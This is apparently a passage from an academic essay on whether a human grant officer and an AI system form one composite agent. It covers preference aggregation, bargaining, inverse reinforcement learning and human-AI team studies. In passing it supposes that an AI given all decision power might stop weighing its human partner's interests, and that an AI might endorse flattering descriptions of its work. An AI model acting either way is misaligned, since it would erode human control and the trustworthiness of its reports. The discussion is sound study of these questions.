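The officer and the AI system agree about the pledge only because each thinks the other is mistaken about how likely the hall is to open. At most one of them can be right, and whatever one gains the other loses. Mongin later called this kind of agreement spurious unanimity. Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler (2004) compared it to two gentlemen who agree to a duel because each is sure he will win.

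The AI system's willingness to sign should also make the officer suspect that it knows something about the hall that she doesn't. If she told it what the builders had said and it showed her the records of earlier repairs, their probabilities would likely move closer together. If both ended up above 0.5, the AI system would no longer want the pledge, and if both ended up below 0.5, the officer would no longer want it. So a pair that shared its evidence before choosing would face this problem less often.

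Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler proposed that a group follow its members' unanimous preferences only when the members agree about the probabilities that matter to the choice. They proved that the group's utility is then a weighted sum of the members' utilities, and its probabilities are a weighted average of theirs. A composite can therefore give weight to both members. For the pledge, the pair could give E a probability of 0.5 and remain indifferent, because it no longer has to follow the members' unanimous preference.

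In 2014 Gilboa, Schmeidler and Larry Samuelson proposed another condition, under which a unanimous preference counts only if a single set of probabilities would lead every member to have it. The pledge fails this condition, because the officer gains only if E is more likely than not and the AI system only if it is less likely. But suppose the officer thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the bus operator will get a licence, the AI system thinks it is 60 per cent, and both would fund the bus at any figure above 50. Their agreement passes although their beliefs differ, because either estimate would lead both to fund the bus.

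Spurious unanimity is harder to dismiss when the members are free to act without the pair. If the composite refuses the pledge, the officer and the AI system could make a side agreement with the same terms, and both would expect to benefit. A composite that keeps blocking what all its members want may not last long. This problem matters less for the grant pair, since the charity's money isn't theirs to bet with and the board would have good reason to forbid side agreements.

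### Weights that depend on who was right

Another option is to keep the unanimity condition but let the composite's aims change over time. In 2017, Andrew Critch studied a machine shared by two parties with different beliefs. Suppose its plan can't be changed to make one party better off without making the other worse off, with each party judging by its own beliefs and preferences. Critch proved that the machine must then give more weight over time to the party whose predictions come true. After each event, it multiplies each party's weight by the probability that party had given to what happened.

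Suppose the officer and the AI system start with equal weights. If the hall opens, her weight becomes 0.9 and the AI system's becomes 0.1, so the pair is glad to fund the theatre. If the hall stays closed, the AI system has the larger weight and the pair is glad to fund the tutoring programme. The pair therefore wants the pledge, as both its members do. Both accept the rule because each expects to end up with more influence.

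This might be a reasonable bargain among rival investors, but it works badly for the officer. Suppose the AI system gives a probability of 80 per cent to what actually happens in each of twenty independent events, and the officer gives it 60 per cent. The ratio of their weights becomes (0.8 / 0.6)²⁰, or about 315 to 1 in the AI system's favour. The officer loses nearly all her say over what the charity is for because she is a worse forecaster. Many people would want the pair to rely on the AI system for forecasts while she kept her influence over aims. Critch's theorem implies that such an arrangement will sometimes turn down deals that both of them want, but that may be better than the officer losing her influence.

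### Bargaining without a common scale

The officer and the AI system could also bargain. John Nash's bargaining solution picks the option with the highest product of the members' gains, measured from what they would get if they failed to agree. Suppose that without an agreement the money goes back to the donor, which both score at 0. With the original scores, the theatre gets 10 × 0 = 0, the tutoring programme 0 × 100 = 0, and the bus service 6 × 70 = 420, so the bus service wins. If the AI system's scores ran from 0 to 1, the bus service would get 4.2 and still win. Because the two sets of scores don't need a common scale, the method is attractive for a person and a machine.

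But the result depends heavily on the fallback. The officer can switch the AI system off and fund the theatre herself. If that is the fallback, no other option would make her better off, so the theatre gets the money. Using Nash's solution therefore means comparing how much each member could get without the other, instead of how much each cares.

A pair that bargains in this way doesn't maximise expected utility. If only the theatre and the tutoring programme had applied, tossing a coin between them would give expected gains of 5 and 50, whose product is 250, so the pair would prefer the coin toss to either grant. An expected utility maximiser never strictly prefers a coin toss to both of its possible results, because the toss can't have a higher expected utility than the better result. The pair violates the independence axiom of expected utility theory, which says that if an agent prefers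 one option to another, it should also prefer a given chance of the first to the same chance of the second, with everything else unchanged. Scott Garrabrant rejects this axiom, arguing that rational agents should be able to commit themselves to values such as fairness through earlier agreements.

### Agents as probability distributions

The methods so far keep beliefs and preferences separate. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2026) instead represents each agent by a single probability distribution over outcomes. As in active inference, a high probability means that the agent both expects an outcome and tends to bring it about. The paper defines the agent's utility as the logarithm of that probability because developers train language models to give a high log-probability to their training text.

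To combine several agents, Lee and colleagues mainly use logarithmic pooling. If agent i gives outcome o the probability Pᵢ(o) and has the weight βᵢ, and the weights sum to 1, then the composite's probability is:

P(o) = (1/Z) × P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ × … × Pₙ(o)^βₙ

Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The formula is closely related to Harsanyi's because it takes a weighted sum of the members' log-probabilities and turns the result back into a distribution. With two members and equal weights, this means multiplying their probabilities for each outcome, taking the square root and rescaling.

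Suppose the officer and the AI system now both lean strongly towards the bus service, but she has some liking for the theatre and it has some liking for the tutoring programme. These numbers follow a construction in the paper:

| | Bus service | Theatre | Tutoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer | 0.899 | 0.100 | 0.001 |
| AI system | 0.899 | 0.001 | 0.100 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.978 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
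| Simple average | 0.899 | 0.0505 | 0.0505 |

For the theatre, the square root of 0.1 × 0.001 is 0.01, which rescaling raises to about 0.011. Each member comes close to vetoing the other's second choice, so the outcome they both favour becomes more likely.

A member gains from joining if its expected log-probability is higher under the pool's distribution than under its own. Under her own distribution, the officer's is 0.899 × ln 0.899 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 + 0.001 × ln 0.001, or about −0.333. Replacing her probabilities outside the logarithms with the pool's raises it to about −0.204. The AI system's figures are the same by symmetry, so both gain. Under the simple average, both members' figures fall to about −0.561. Averaging is like drawing lots and letting the winner decide, so each member risks the outcome it most wants to avoid.

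Lee and colleagues prove that averaging can never make some members better off without making another worse off. Logarithmic pooling can't do it either when there are two members and two outcomes, because the pooled probability always falls between theirs. If the officer gives the theatre 0.9 and the AI system gives it 0.6, pooling with equal weights gives about 0.79, so the AI system gains and the officer loses. If one member favours the theatre and the other favours the only alternative, both lose. With three or more outcomes, logarithmic pooling can make every member better off for some distributions. For others, such as when each member strongly favours a different outcome, no positive weights can do this.

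By this measure, the officer would do even better if the bus service got the grant every time, which would give her ln 0.899, or about −0.106. Much of her gain therefore comes from the pool choosing her favourite more consistently than she would have alone, and she could have had that without the AI system by acting more decisively.

The problem of comparing scales arises again here, because an agent with a sharply peaked distribution has larger differences between its utilities and therefore more influence on the pool. Developers can make a language model's choices more or less peaked by changing a setting called temperature, so the charity's software supplier could change the AI system's influence without changing its order of preference. The method also doesn't settle the dispute about the village hall. A probability of 0.9 could mean that the officer expects the hall to open or that she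 wants it to, and the pledge is difficult because expecting and wanting are different.

Another of their results concerns the parts of a member. Suppose the officer is herself a composite of two equally weighted parts, one fond of the theatre and one devoted to the bus service:

| | Bus service | Theatre | Tutoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theatre part | 0.082 | 0.909 | 0.009 |
| Bus part | 0.9989 | 0.0011 | 0.00001 |

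Pooling these two gives back the officer's original distribution, apart from rounding. If the parts divide her weight between them, the pair's distribution doesn't change either. But the theatre part's expected log-probability falls from about −0.33 on its own to −2.50 in the pair, and the bus part's falls from about −0.01 to −0.20. Both parts therefore lose when the officer joins the AI system, even though she gains as a whole.

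Lee and colleagues prove that, for any group in which every member gains, splitting a member into sufficiently different parts can produce a part that does not gain. Splitting a member into exact copies avoids this, because each copy gains as much as the original did. So whether everyone benefits from a composite depends on what counts as a member. The Prague group's toy model, in which a single principal has several parts with different wants, raises the same difficulty. An AI system could serve the officer well by her own overall standard while one of the things she cares about fares steadily worse.

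### A composite without a single utility function

Richard Ngo, who co-wrote that work, doubts that a composite has to maximise one utility function. In 2025 he proposed a theory of coalitional agency, in which agents consist of parts that cooperate and compete, and that may have parts of their own. He objects that weighted sums provide no way to keep respecting each member's interests after the merger.

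He illustrates this with two agents who want cake, and the same thing happens with money. Suppose the charity has £10,000, the officer's utility is the number of pounds that go to the theatre, and the AI system's is the number that go to tutoring. The pair gives everything to the theatre if her weight is higher, and everything to tutoring if the AI system's is higher. If the weights are equal, the pair doesn't care how it divides the money, so the smallest incentive could move all of it from one to the other. An even split, which many people would consider the natural compromise, is never the pair's unique first choice.

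One reader replied that this misunderstands what it means to value every pound equally. Such an agent would accept getting nothing half the time if it got slightly more than twice as much money the other half. The two could therefore agree to fund whichever cause is cheaper to help on the day, and both would expect to gain. If each pound mattered less to them than the one before, a weighted sum would usually split the money anyway. Ngo accepted this but argued that the deal is fragile. During bargaining, each has a reason to exaggerate how hard its own cause is to help, to get better terms, and whoever later realises that it will get nothing more has a reason to withdraw. Outsiders could also redirect the money by subsidising one of the causes.

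For these reasons Ngo thinks that agents who can't verify each other's honesty should agree on a decision procedure rather than a utility function. The procedure should be incentive-compatible, meaning that each member does best by following it. A familiar example is letting one person cut a cake and the other choose a piece. Ngo suggests a different mechanism for each part of the work:

- A prediction market for beliefs. Members buy and sell claims about events such as the hall's opening, and the price serves as the composite's probability.
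- An auction for plans. Members bid for the right to carry out a plan and collect the reward, so they have no reason to bid more than they expect the plan to earn.
- A vote for values. The composite draws one ballot at random, so that each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes.

The random ballot gives members a reason to compromise. If the officer votes for the theatre and the AI system for the tutoring programme, each option has an even chance of winning, which is worth 5 to her and 50 to the AI system. The bus service is worth 6 and 70, so both do better by agreeing to vote for it. They can agree without comparing their scales, and either can return to its first choice if the other breaks the agreement. Ngo acknowledges that this also gives members a reason to begin with extreme positions, so that they have something to give up.

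A composite of this kind could still have beliefs and goals, if the market's prices count as its beliefs and the results of its votes as its goals. Ngo hypothesises that utility maximisers who bargained over how to make decisions together would often arrive at something like this. He cites Critch's theorem in support, because the arrangement it describes also gives more influence to members whose predictions come true, but he calls the work vague and tentative.

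Another reader thought the proposal gave up too much, because two agents shouldn't settle for a merger if a different one would leave both better off. The mergers that can't be improved in this way are the ones that maximise a weighted sum of the agents' utilities (with a coin toss beforehand if the weights leave a tie). Ngo answered that agents often can't build the ideal merger. It might be most efficient for the AI system to make every decision while taking full account of the officer's interests. But once it had that power, nothing would force it to keep considering her interests, so she would be sensible to keep some control even if this sometimes led to inconsistent decisions. The reader suggested that two AI systems could avoid this problem by supervising the construction of a successor together and giving it their resources. Ngo thought this would work only if their utility functions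 were written out in their code, which they aren't in a neural network. The reader then suggested that AI systems might develop ways to prove to each other what their internals contain.

One member of the grant pair, the officer, is a person, so nobody can inspect her utility function or replace her with a successor that contains half of it, whatever future AI systems can prove to each other. Ngo's argument is therefore strongest for pairs like this one, whose members have to keep using a procedure that both can rely on.

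Another objection is that nothing new is needed, because a single agent could choose to listen to others and act as their coalition would want. Ngo compared this to saying that economists don't need the concept of a company because individuals could sign all the contracts themselves. They could in principle, but it would be hard to explain a dispute over a company's staff policy without mentioning the company.

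One critic argued that successful coalitions become single agents. A Portuguese man o' war, for example, is a colony of small organisms that each do a specialised job, but it behaves so much like one animal that people mistake it for a jellyfish. In the critic's view, the parts of any highly optimised agent similarly come to serve one purpose, and the whole can then be described as maximising expected utility. Ngo replied that this is true only of agents that plan well enough to take everything into account. In other agents, a part that suspects a clever plan will fail should be able to say so, even if it can't explain the problem in the planner's terms. The officer does this whenever she strikes out an applicant because something about the site visit bothered her, even though the AI system's criteria don't cover it.

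If Ngo is right, the pair's record of grants may be misleading. Suppose the theatre and the tutoring programme are the only applicants every year, and the members agree to take turns choosing. An analyst who assumed that the pair had one utility function would have to conclude that it valued variety, which neither member does. The analyst would also predict the wrong grant if the tutoring programme closed and a chess club applied in its place. A pair that valued variety might fund the club in the AI system's year, but if the AI system preferred the theatre to the club, the theatre would get the money twice in a row.

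## Reading the pair's values from what it does

If the charity's board wants to know what the pair values but has only a list of past grants, it faces a problem that machine-learning researchers, when studying a single agent, call inverse reinforcement learning. They observe what the agent does and try to infer its reward function, the score it tries to maximize, which plays the same role here as a utility function. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that how accurate the inferred function must be depends on its purpose. Any reward function that produces the same grants will do if the board wants software that copies the pair's decisions, but the board needs the correct one to learn what the pair values.

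### Many values fit the same grants

Several utility functions usually fit the same grants, even if we ignore the one that scores every outcome equally. Watching the pair in different conditions helps. For example, a year with strong urban applicants would show whether the pair values reliable benefit or favours the countryside. But the board also needs a behavioural model, an assumption about how the pair's values lead to its choices.

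Suppose the pair faces the same choice a hundred times, between giving a grant to a choir and giving it to a chess club, and picks the choir 73 times. If the pair always picks the option it scores highest, it must score the two equally, because otherwise it would make the same choice every time. A common alternative assumes that choices are noisy, with the chance of picking an option proportional to *e* raised to the power of its score. Under that assumption, the choir scores about one point more than the chess club. The list of grants doesn't show which assumption is right.

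Skalse and Abate think that no behavioural model of people will ever be free of error. Most models assume that people discount the future at a constant rate and don't mind risk, though psychologists have found otherwise. Skalse and Abate also cite Freedman and colleagues, who found that a mistake about which options the agent had can ruin the inference. That mistake is easy to make with the grant pair. An observer who thought that the officer chose from all forty applications would conclude that she had rejected the youth theatre, when its application never reached her.

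### Values and mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent by a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes the agent's biases and limits. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. So a pair that never funds the theatre might want to fund it above all else and be very bad at getting what it wants.

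Preferring simple explanations does not exclude absurd ones like these. Armstrong and Mindermann show that some absurd explanations are among the simplest, when simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. The pair might want nothing and follow a fixed routine. It might want exactly the grants it makes, each for its own sake. Or it might want to avoid exactly those grants and always do the opposite of what it wants. Each of these explanations requires little more than a description of what the pair does.

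A sensible explanation might be that the pair wants reliable benefit but gives too much weight to the first application it reads. This explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify how strong the bias is in each situation. Another explanation of about the same length reverses both the pair's goal and its planning, so that the pair hates reliable benefit but plans so badly that it keeps producing it.

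More observation wouldn't help, because the argument already assumes that the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation. One weakness of the argument is that program length depends on the programming language, so the result covers only languages that can express a few basic operations briefly. Another is that the claim that sensible explanations are longer is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with examples from psychology.

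They conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions" about what an agent is likely to want or what counts as roughly rational. People seem to share many such assumptions about each other, since they often agree about who made a mistake. For example, hardly anyone thinks the loser of a chess game wanted to lose. We have had much less practice judging pairs of a person and an AI, so it is less clear which assumptions to use for them.

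### How much say each member has

With a pair, the observer also has to work out how the members' influence combines. Economists face the same problem with couples. They often treat a household as maximising a weighted sum of the partners' utilities, with weights that reflect each partner's bargaining power. *Production Heterogeneity in Collective Labor Supply Models with Children* (2025) takes this approach and treats the bargaining itself as a "black box".

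Suppose the officer and the AI system each score two projects, X and Y, and the pair maximises a weighted sum of their scores, with weight w on the officer's score and 1 − w on the AI system's.

| | Officer | AI system | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 2 | 10w + 2(1 − w) = 2 + 8w |
| Y | 4 | 6 | 4w + 6(1 − w) = 6 − 2w |

If the pair chooses X, then 2 + 8w is greater than 6 − 2w, so w is greater than 0.4. The choice doesn't narrow w any further, so the officer might have slightly less say than the AI system, or she might have all of it.

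To find w more exactly, the charity can make Y gradually more attractive to the officer alone. Perhaps Y's organisers add things she cares about and the AI system's criteria ignore, such as evening performances. If her score for Y has risen to s when the pair becomes indifferent, then 2 + 8w = sw + 6(1 − w), which gives

w = 4 / (14 − s)

If the pair becomes indifferent when s is 6, w is 0.5. If it still prefers X until s reaches 10, w is 1.

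Jørgensen and colleagues had a similar problem in their voting simulation. Each country's pollution level gave them one equation with two unknowns: how much the country wanted to pollute and how much it minded the world's total. To find one of the unknowns, they first changed preferences only in the other countries and measured how the country responded to the new total. They assumed this unknown stayed the same when they later changed the country's own preferences.

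### What the calculation takes for granted

The estimate of w depends heavily on the scores. If the officer's true score for X is 8 instead of 10, indifference at s = 6 means w is about 0.67. The two members' scores also need a common scale, which is hard to justify for a person and an AI. If all the AI's scores were ten times higher, the same choices would give a w of about 0.91.

The charity might get the scores by asking each member to judge projects alone, but then it has to assume that each member wants the same things when they work together. Economists make a similar assumption when they use data on single people to study couples, and *It's complicated* (2026) develops a test of it. The assumption is hard to test partly because sharing can look like a change of taste. Two people who start driving to work in one car may buy less petrol without caring any less about driving. Likewise,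 an officer who stops reading budgets after the AI system arrives may care about them as much as before.

The weight also has to stay the same while the charity changes the scores. *Identification of Time-Varying Transformation Models with Fixed Effects* (2020) reports that a study by Lise and Yamada found that the weights in Japanese households change. An officer who has just caught the AI system in a bad error may insist on her own view for the next month, and an estimate from that month would overstate her usual power.

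Finally, the pair has to be maximising a weighted sum, without mistakes. The screening procedure doesn't do that. The theatre stays off the shortlist however much the officer likes it, as if her weight were 0. But she strikes out the tutoring programme however highly the AI system scores it, as if her weight were 1, so no single w fits both decisions.

The charity can check some of this by using its estimate to predict another choice. Suppose w is 0.5, the officer scores two new projects 9 and 3, and the AI system scores them 2 and 7. Their weighted sums are 5.5 and 5, so the pair should choose the first project, which the officer prefers. If it doesn't, at least one of the assumptions is wrong, though the charity won't yet know which.

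### When one member has all the weight

If w is 1, the pair's values are the officer's. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) builds this into assistance games by giving the robot the same reward as the human, which the robot has to learn during the game. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that finding the best joint plan amounts to solving a problem with one decision-maker, a "coordinator" who sees everything that both players see and gives each of them a policy. This may help explain why Kenton and colleagues' procedure treated the two players as one agent.

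Even here, reading the person's values directly from her actions can be a mistake. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. The reward is θ for each paperclip and 1 − θ for each staple. The person first makes two items, then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. Working alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one item of each kind, worth 1. But if the robot inferred that she wanted staples and made 90 of them, its work would be worth only 45.9. If she makes one of each, and the robot understands that she values them almost equally, it makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.02 in her own work to gain 4.1 in the robot's. An observer who took her action at face value would think she had no preference.

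An officer may teach an AI system in the same way. When she strikes out a glossy application, she may be rejecting that applicant or showing the AI system that gloss doesn't impress her. The meaning of her action depends on what she would have done if she had wanted something else. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) puts this in terms of a robot whose beliefs depend on the human's entire policy as well as the action it has just seen.

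The weight w doesn't measure who does the work. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help build houses in Minecraft without telling it which house the player wanted, out of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. In tests with a simulated player, the assistant built about 27 per cent of the goal, and the player's own actions fell from 200 to 158. The assistant also learned from corrections. When it had built the walls too tall and a human player broke one block, it inferred the right height and removed the other extra blocks. The assistant did a good deal of the building, but the score counted only progress towards the player's house.

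In an assistance game, the person already knows what she wants, and her wants don't change. This doesn't describe an officer who comes to care about isolated villages while reading applications with the AI system. If the AI system's choice of what to show her helped form the new value, it influenced what the pair ended up valuing, even if w was 1 throughout.

If w is 0, the officer only approves what the AI system has chosen, and changing her scores has no effect on the grants. This is easy to confuse with agreement. If both members score X above Y, the pair chooses X whatever w is, so we can't tell from a year of agreement who has more influence. An estimate of 0 could also be wrong for rare cases, since an officer who signs two hundred ordinary grants without thinking about them might still refuse to fund a fraudulent charity. Even if she never refuses anything, the grants may reflect the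 software company's values.

### Values that neither member has

The pair may also have values that no weighting of its members' values would produce, but behaviour unlike either member's isn't enough to show this. For example, *Stochastic Revealed Preferences with Measurement Error* (2018) describes a household model in which two partners who are each consistent over time may be inconsistent together.

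Suppose the officer values a benefit 10 per cent less for each year she has to wait, the AI system values it 50 per cent less, and their valuations count equally in the pair's choices. They can fund a project that produces 10 units of benefit in two years or one that produces 13 in three years. For the pair, the earlier benefit is worth 10 × (0.81 + 0.25)/2 = 5.3, and the later one is worth 13 × (0.729 + 0.125)/2, or about 5.55, so the pair plans to wait. Two years later, if it can still change its plan, the choice is between 10 now and 13 × (0.9 + 0.5)/2 = 9.1 in a year, so it takes the smaller benefit. The pair reverses its choice even though, at both times, the officer prefers to wait and the AI system prefers the earlier benefit.

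A pair's choice is stronger evidence when both members preferred the same alternative, because no weighted sum of their preferences would favour the choice over that alternative. The pair that funded the mobile library did something similar, since both members opposed the grant. But that result came from a simple rule about which member answers which question, and a mistake could produce a similar result.

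The pair may also combine its members' actions without combining their values. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) gives the example of a rat that sometimes wants a big cheese and a small blue one, and at other times wants the big cheese and a small pink one. Blending the two behaviours is different from deciding to get all three cheeses and then finding the best route. Suppose the officer would spend £10,000 on a roof for the theatre, and the AI system would spend it on a minibus for the tutoring programme. If the pair gives each applicant £5,000, it may get half a roof and no minibus. Hardly any set of values would justify splitting the money this way, so the grants don't show that the pair's values are a compromise between its members' values.

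The pair that chose between two bus operators to take villagers to a clinic is a better candidate. The AI system aimed only at accurate forecasts, and the officer funded the operator with the higher forecast. Suppose we try to describe them as maximising a weighted sum of their scores. The officer's score is the forecast for the operator she funds. The AI system loses the square of the difference between its forecast and the result, which is 1 if the villager reaches the clinic and 0 if not. The second operator's true chance of getting a villager there is 66 per cent. With equal weights, an honest forecast for that operator gives an expected total of 0.66 − 0.2244, or about 0.44, while a forecast of 100 per cent gives 1 − 0.34, or 0.66. A pair that maximised this sum would therefore exaggerate its forecast.

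Giving the officer less weight reduces the exaggeration but doesn't remove it unless her weight is 0. With a weight of 0, the pair would care only about accuracy, and it would fund the first operator, whose results are slightly easier to forecast. The real pair forecasts honestly and funds the second operator, and no value of w fits that behavior. The behavior does fit the aim of getting villagers to the clinic, an aim neither member has.

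This still doesn't make the aim the pair's own. The charity's board set up the arrangement, presumably because it wanted villagers to reach the clinic. If the board would redesign the work whenever too few villagers got there, the aim is more plausibly the board's.

### Five criteria for attributing values to a pair

One criterion that doesn't depend on the members' scores is predictive gain. Attributing a value to the pair should improve predictions of grants the observer hasn't yet seen, compared with describing the members' separate aims and the rules they follow. A year with only one eligible applicant can't test this, because every set of values predicts the same grant. The criterion also may not identify exactly what the pair values. Valuing buses, valuing transport and wanting villagers to be less lonely might all lead to the same predictions until a telephone befriending scheme applies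 for a grant.

The value should also stay the same when circumstances change, even if the pair's choices change. If the pair values access to health care, it should fund buses while the nearest clinic is ten miles away and stop when one opens in the village. If it keeps funding buses after that, it may be acting out of habit rather than because it values access to health care.

A value depends on both members if it would disappear when either one left and nobody took over the role. If the officer would go on pursuing the value without the AI system, it is probably hers. If it depends on both members but would survive when a competent successor arrived, it more plausibly belongs to the pair. This test is better than requiring the pair's values to shift whenever either member's do, as they do in a weighted sum with w strictly between 0 and 1, because a composite agent's goals should survive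 one member's change of mind.

Values differ from goals in that they persist across tasks. A pair that values reaching isolated people should show it when choosing volunteers and planning events as well as when awarding grants. The charity has to check that the officer isn't just carrying her own values from task to task, which it could do by giving some of the tasks to a different officer.

The last and least reliable criterion is endorsement, meaning that the members accept the value when someone describes it to them. Armstrong and Mindermann mention evidence that people assess their own values differently depending on the order of the questions. An AI system may agree with almost any flattering description of its work, and an organisation can have a settled preference that everyone in it would deny.

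The criteria can conflict. Suppose the pair funds one in four new applicants but one in fifteen repeat applicants, although outside reviewers rate the two groups equally. The AI system attaches the reasons for earlier rejections to each file, and the officer sees the list of old faults and turns the applicant down. Alone, she would have forgotten the faults, and the AI system would have ranked both groups the same. The pattern continues when the budget changes and when the pair chooses volunteers, but both members would reject it if they saw the figures.

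| | Clinic pair | Pair that rejects returning applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive gain | yes | yes |
| Stability | yes if the clinic changes its hours, no if the forecasts become biased | yes |
| Dependence on both members | yes | yes |
| Persistence across tasks | no | yes |
| Endorsement | probably | no |

The clinic pair fails on persistence because its aim depends on what the charity asks the AI system to forecast. If the charity asked for forecasts of library loans, the officer would fund the library with the highest forecast, and villagers' appointments would no longer affect the decision. Getting villagers to the clinic is at most a goal the pair has in one task.

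The other pair passes four of the five, yet it seems more natural to say that it values good projects and makes a systematic mistake than that it values new applicants for their own sake. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument implies that behaviour alone can't settle which description is right. Whether the members endorse the pattern can serve as the missing normative assumption. If they see the figures and remove the old notes from the files, the pattern was a mistake by their own standards. If they keep the notes and argue that new applicants deserve a better chance, they have started to treat it as a value. What they do about the figures is better evidence than what they say, especially for the AI system.

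The first three criteria already give good reason to think the pair has a pattern of its own. Endorsement therefore matters more for deciding whether that pattern is a value or a mistake than for deciding whether it exists.

### Useful description or inner state?

These criteria mostly concern what the pair does, which Dennett considers the right place to look. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) take a similar view of agents, including organisations. They call something an agent whenever it is useful to describe it as pursuing goals, so a robot may be an agent while it is working and a piece of metal when someone recycles it. They add that people's competing goals can produce behaviour that doesn't fit any utility function.

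Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) draw a more radical conclusion from the same approach in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. They argue that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a model fits a system, and that several interpretations can be equally valid if each predicts well in its own context. Choosing a model is harder when systems interact. In one of their examples, two mice compete for cheese, and one sees the other walk away from it. The one that left may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell. To find out what it wants, the observer has to model what each mouse thinks about the other, and these models soon become too large to compute.

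If they are right, then in planning next year's budget the board might truthfully describe the pair as wanting reliable benefit, and in explaining why a risky applicant lost, as wanting to avoid embarrassment. But not every description is acceptable. Abel and colleagues joke that a rock could have the goal of convincing all observers that it is a rock. Giving the rock that goal doesn't help us predict anything we couldn't predict from knowing it's a rock. If two descriptions of the pair predict different decisions on the next grant, at least one of the predictions will be wrong.

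List and others who require internal states would want more than successful prediction. *The syntax and semantics of goals* describes having a goal as having a mental state that directs behaviour towards whatever is likely to achieve the goal. The clinic pair's behaviour fits the aim of getting villagers to their appointments, and the forecasts represent that outcome, but no state in either member makes it a goal. Dennett could still attribute the aim to the pair, at least within the range of changes where the aim predicts its behaviour well, but List would have reason to refuse.

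Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that one can find goals by looking inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two artificial classification tasks, then trained another classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. It did no better than chance. They argue that this is because many different arrangements of weights can serve the same goal. A goal can also depend on things outside the system, as when a mouse looks for something yellow without any idea that it is looking for cheese.

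The experiment is weak evidence about larger systems. Sorting points into two groups hardly involves a goal, and a network's weights are not the only place to look for one. Sen Sharma and colleagues had more success by examining a language model's activity while it worked. Such methods might find a goal in the AI, but they can't be applied to the whole pair, because one member is a person.

The pair's shared record is easier to examine. Suppose it contains a standard such as "prefer projects that reach isolated people". In a practice round, researchers could change this to "prefer projects that reach young people" and see whether the grants shift to match. If they do, the record helps guide the pair's choices, as an internal state would. If the grants stay the same, the written standard doesn't affect them, and something else produces the pattern.

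### Assigning utility functions to physical systems

Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, proposes a way to assign utility functions without first deciding what counts as an agent. Preference utilitarianism is the view that one should satisfy preferences as far as possible, and Oesterheld wants to define it for a world made only of physical parts. He uses cellular automata, simple model worlds in which each cell has a state and a fixed rule determines the next state of every cell. Any finite arrangement of cells is a structure, and the probability that a structure has the utility function u is

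P(u | structure) = P(structure | u) × P(u) / P(structure)

P(structure | u) is the probability that a roughly rational agent would choose this structure if it wanted to maximise u. P(u) is how plausible u is to begin with, and Oesterheld suggests giving simpler utility functions a higher probability. A structure with no apparent purpose should mostly get constant utility functions, which don't affect any decision.

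We can apply this to the grant pair by treating the officer, the AI system and their record as one structure. We consider only three utility functions, and the numbers are invented.

| Utility function | P(u) | P(structure given u) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable benefit | 0.2 | 0.06 | 77% |
| Help for the countryside | 0.3 | 0.01 | 19% |
| Every outcome equal | 0.5 | 0.001 | 3% |

The constant function, which values every outcome equally, is the most plausible at first because it is the simplest. But it explains the choice of this arrangement poorly, since someone who didn't care what happened would have had no reason to choose it over countless others.

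Oesterheld's proposal combines parts of both sides of the dispute by looking at how the system is built as well as what it does. The 77 per cent measures how far the utility function that values reliable benefit counts as the pair's. It isn't the chance that the pair secretly wants reliable benefit, because Oesterheld says there are no "true intentions" behind the structure for the formula to reveal.

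The formula also avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed explanations by assuming that the agent is roughly rational, which is itself a normative assumption. A roughly rational agent that hated reliable benefit wouldn't choose a structure that produces it. Oesterheld accepts that the starting probabilities are subjective and that philosophers disagree about what a rational choice is. Two observers could therefore apply the formula correctly to the same pair and reach different conclusions about what it values.

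Adding up everyone's preferences raises a further difficulty. Oesterheld's total includes every finite structure, so the officer, the AI system and the pair would each contribute. If all three want reliable benefit, the formula counts that preference at least three times, although only one person and one machine are at work. He does not try to solve the problem of comparing different individuals' utilities. Anyone using the formula to make decisions would have to ask whether the pair's preferences deserve weight beyond what its members already have.

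## What studies of people working with AI show

Researchers have run hundreds of experiments on people working with AI. Those discussed here weren't designed to test whether a person and an AI can form one agent, but their results can bear on the question. If a pair reached results that neither member's own abilities explained, and each member kept adjusting to the other, that would be some evidence for a composite agent. Better evidence would be a series of choices that matched neither member's earlier preferences, like the grant to the village bus service, but kept following the same standard. Two separate agents can also show all of these signs, so a study that finds only one leaves the question open.

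### Whether pairs outperform their members

Most of the experiments measure performance. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They used Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two average scores in standard deviations. On average, pairs did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two members working alone (g = −0.23, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07). They call a gain over people alone "augmentation" and use "synergy" only when a pair beats both of its members.

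Much depended on which member was stronger. When the person was better alone, the pair beat both members by 0.46 on average, but when the AI was better, the pair fell short of it by 0.54. One experiment that they discuss used the same set-up for several tasks, including these two:

| | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

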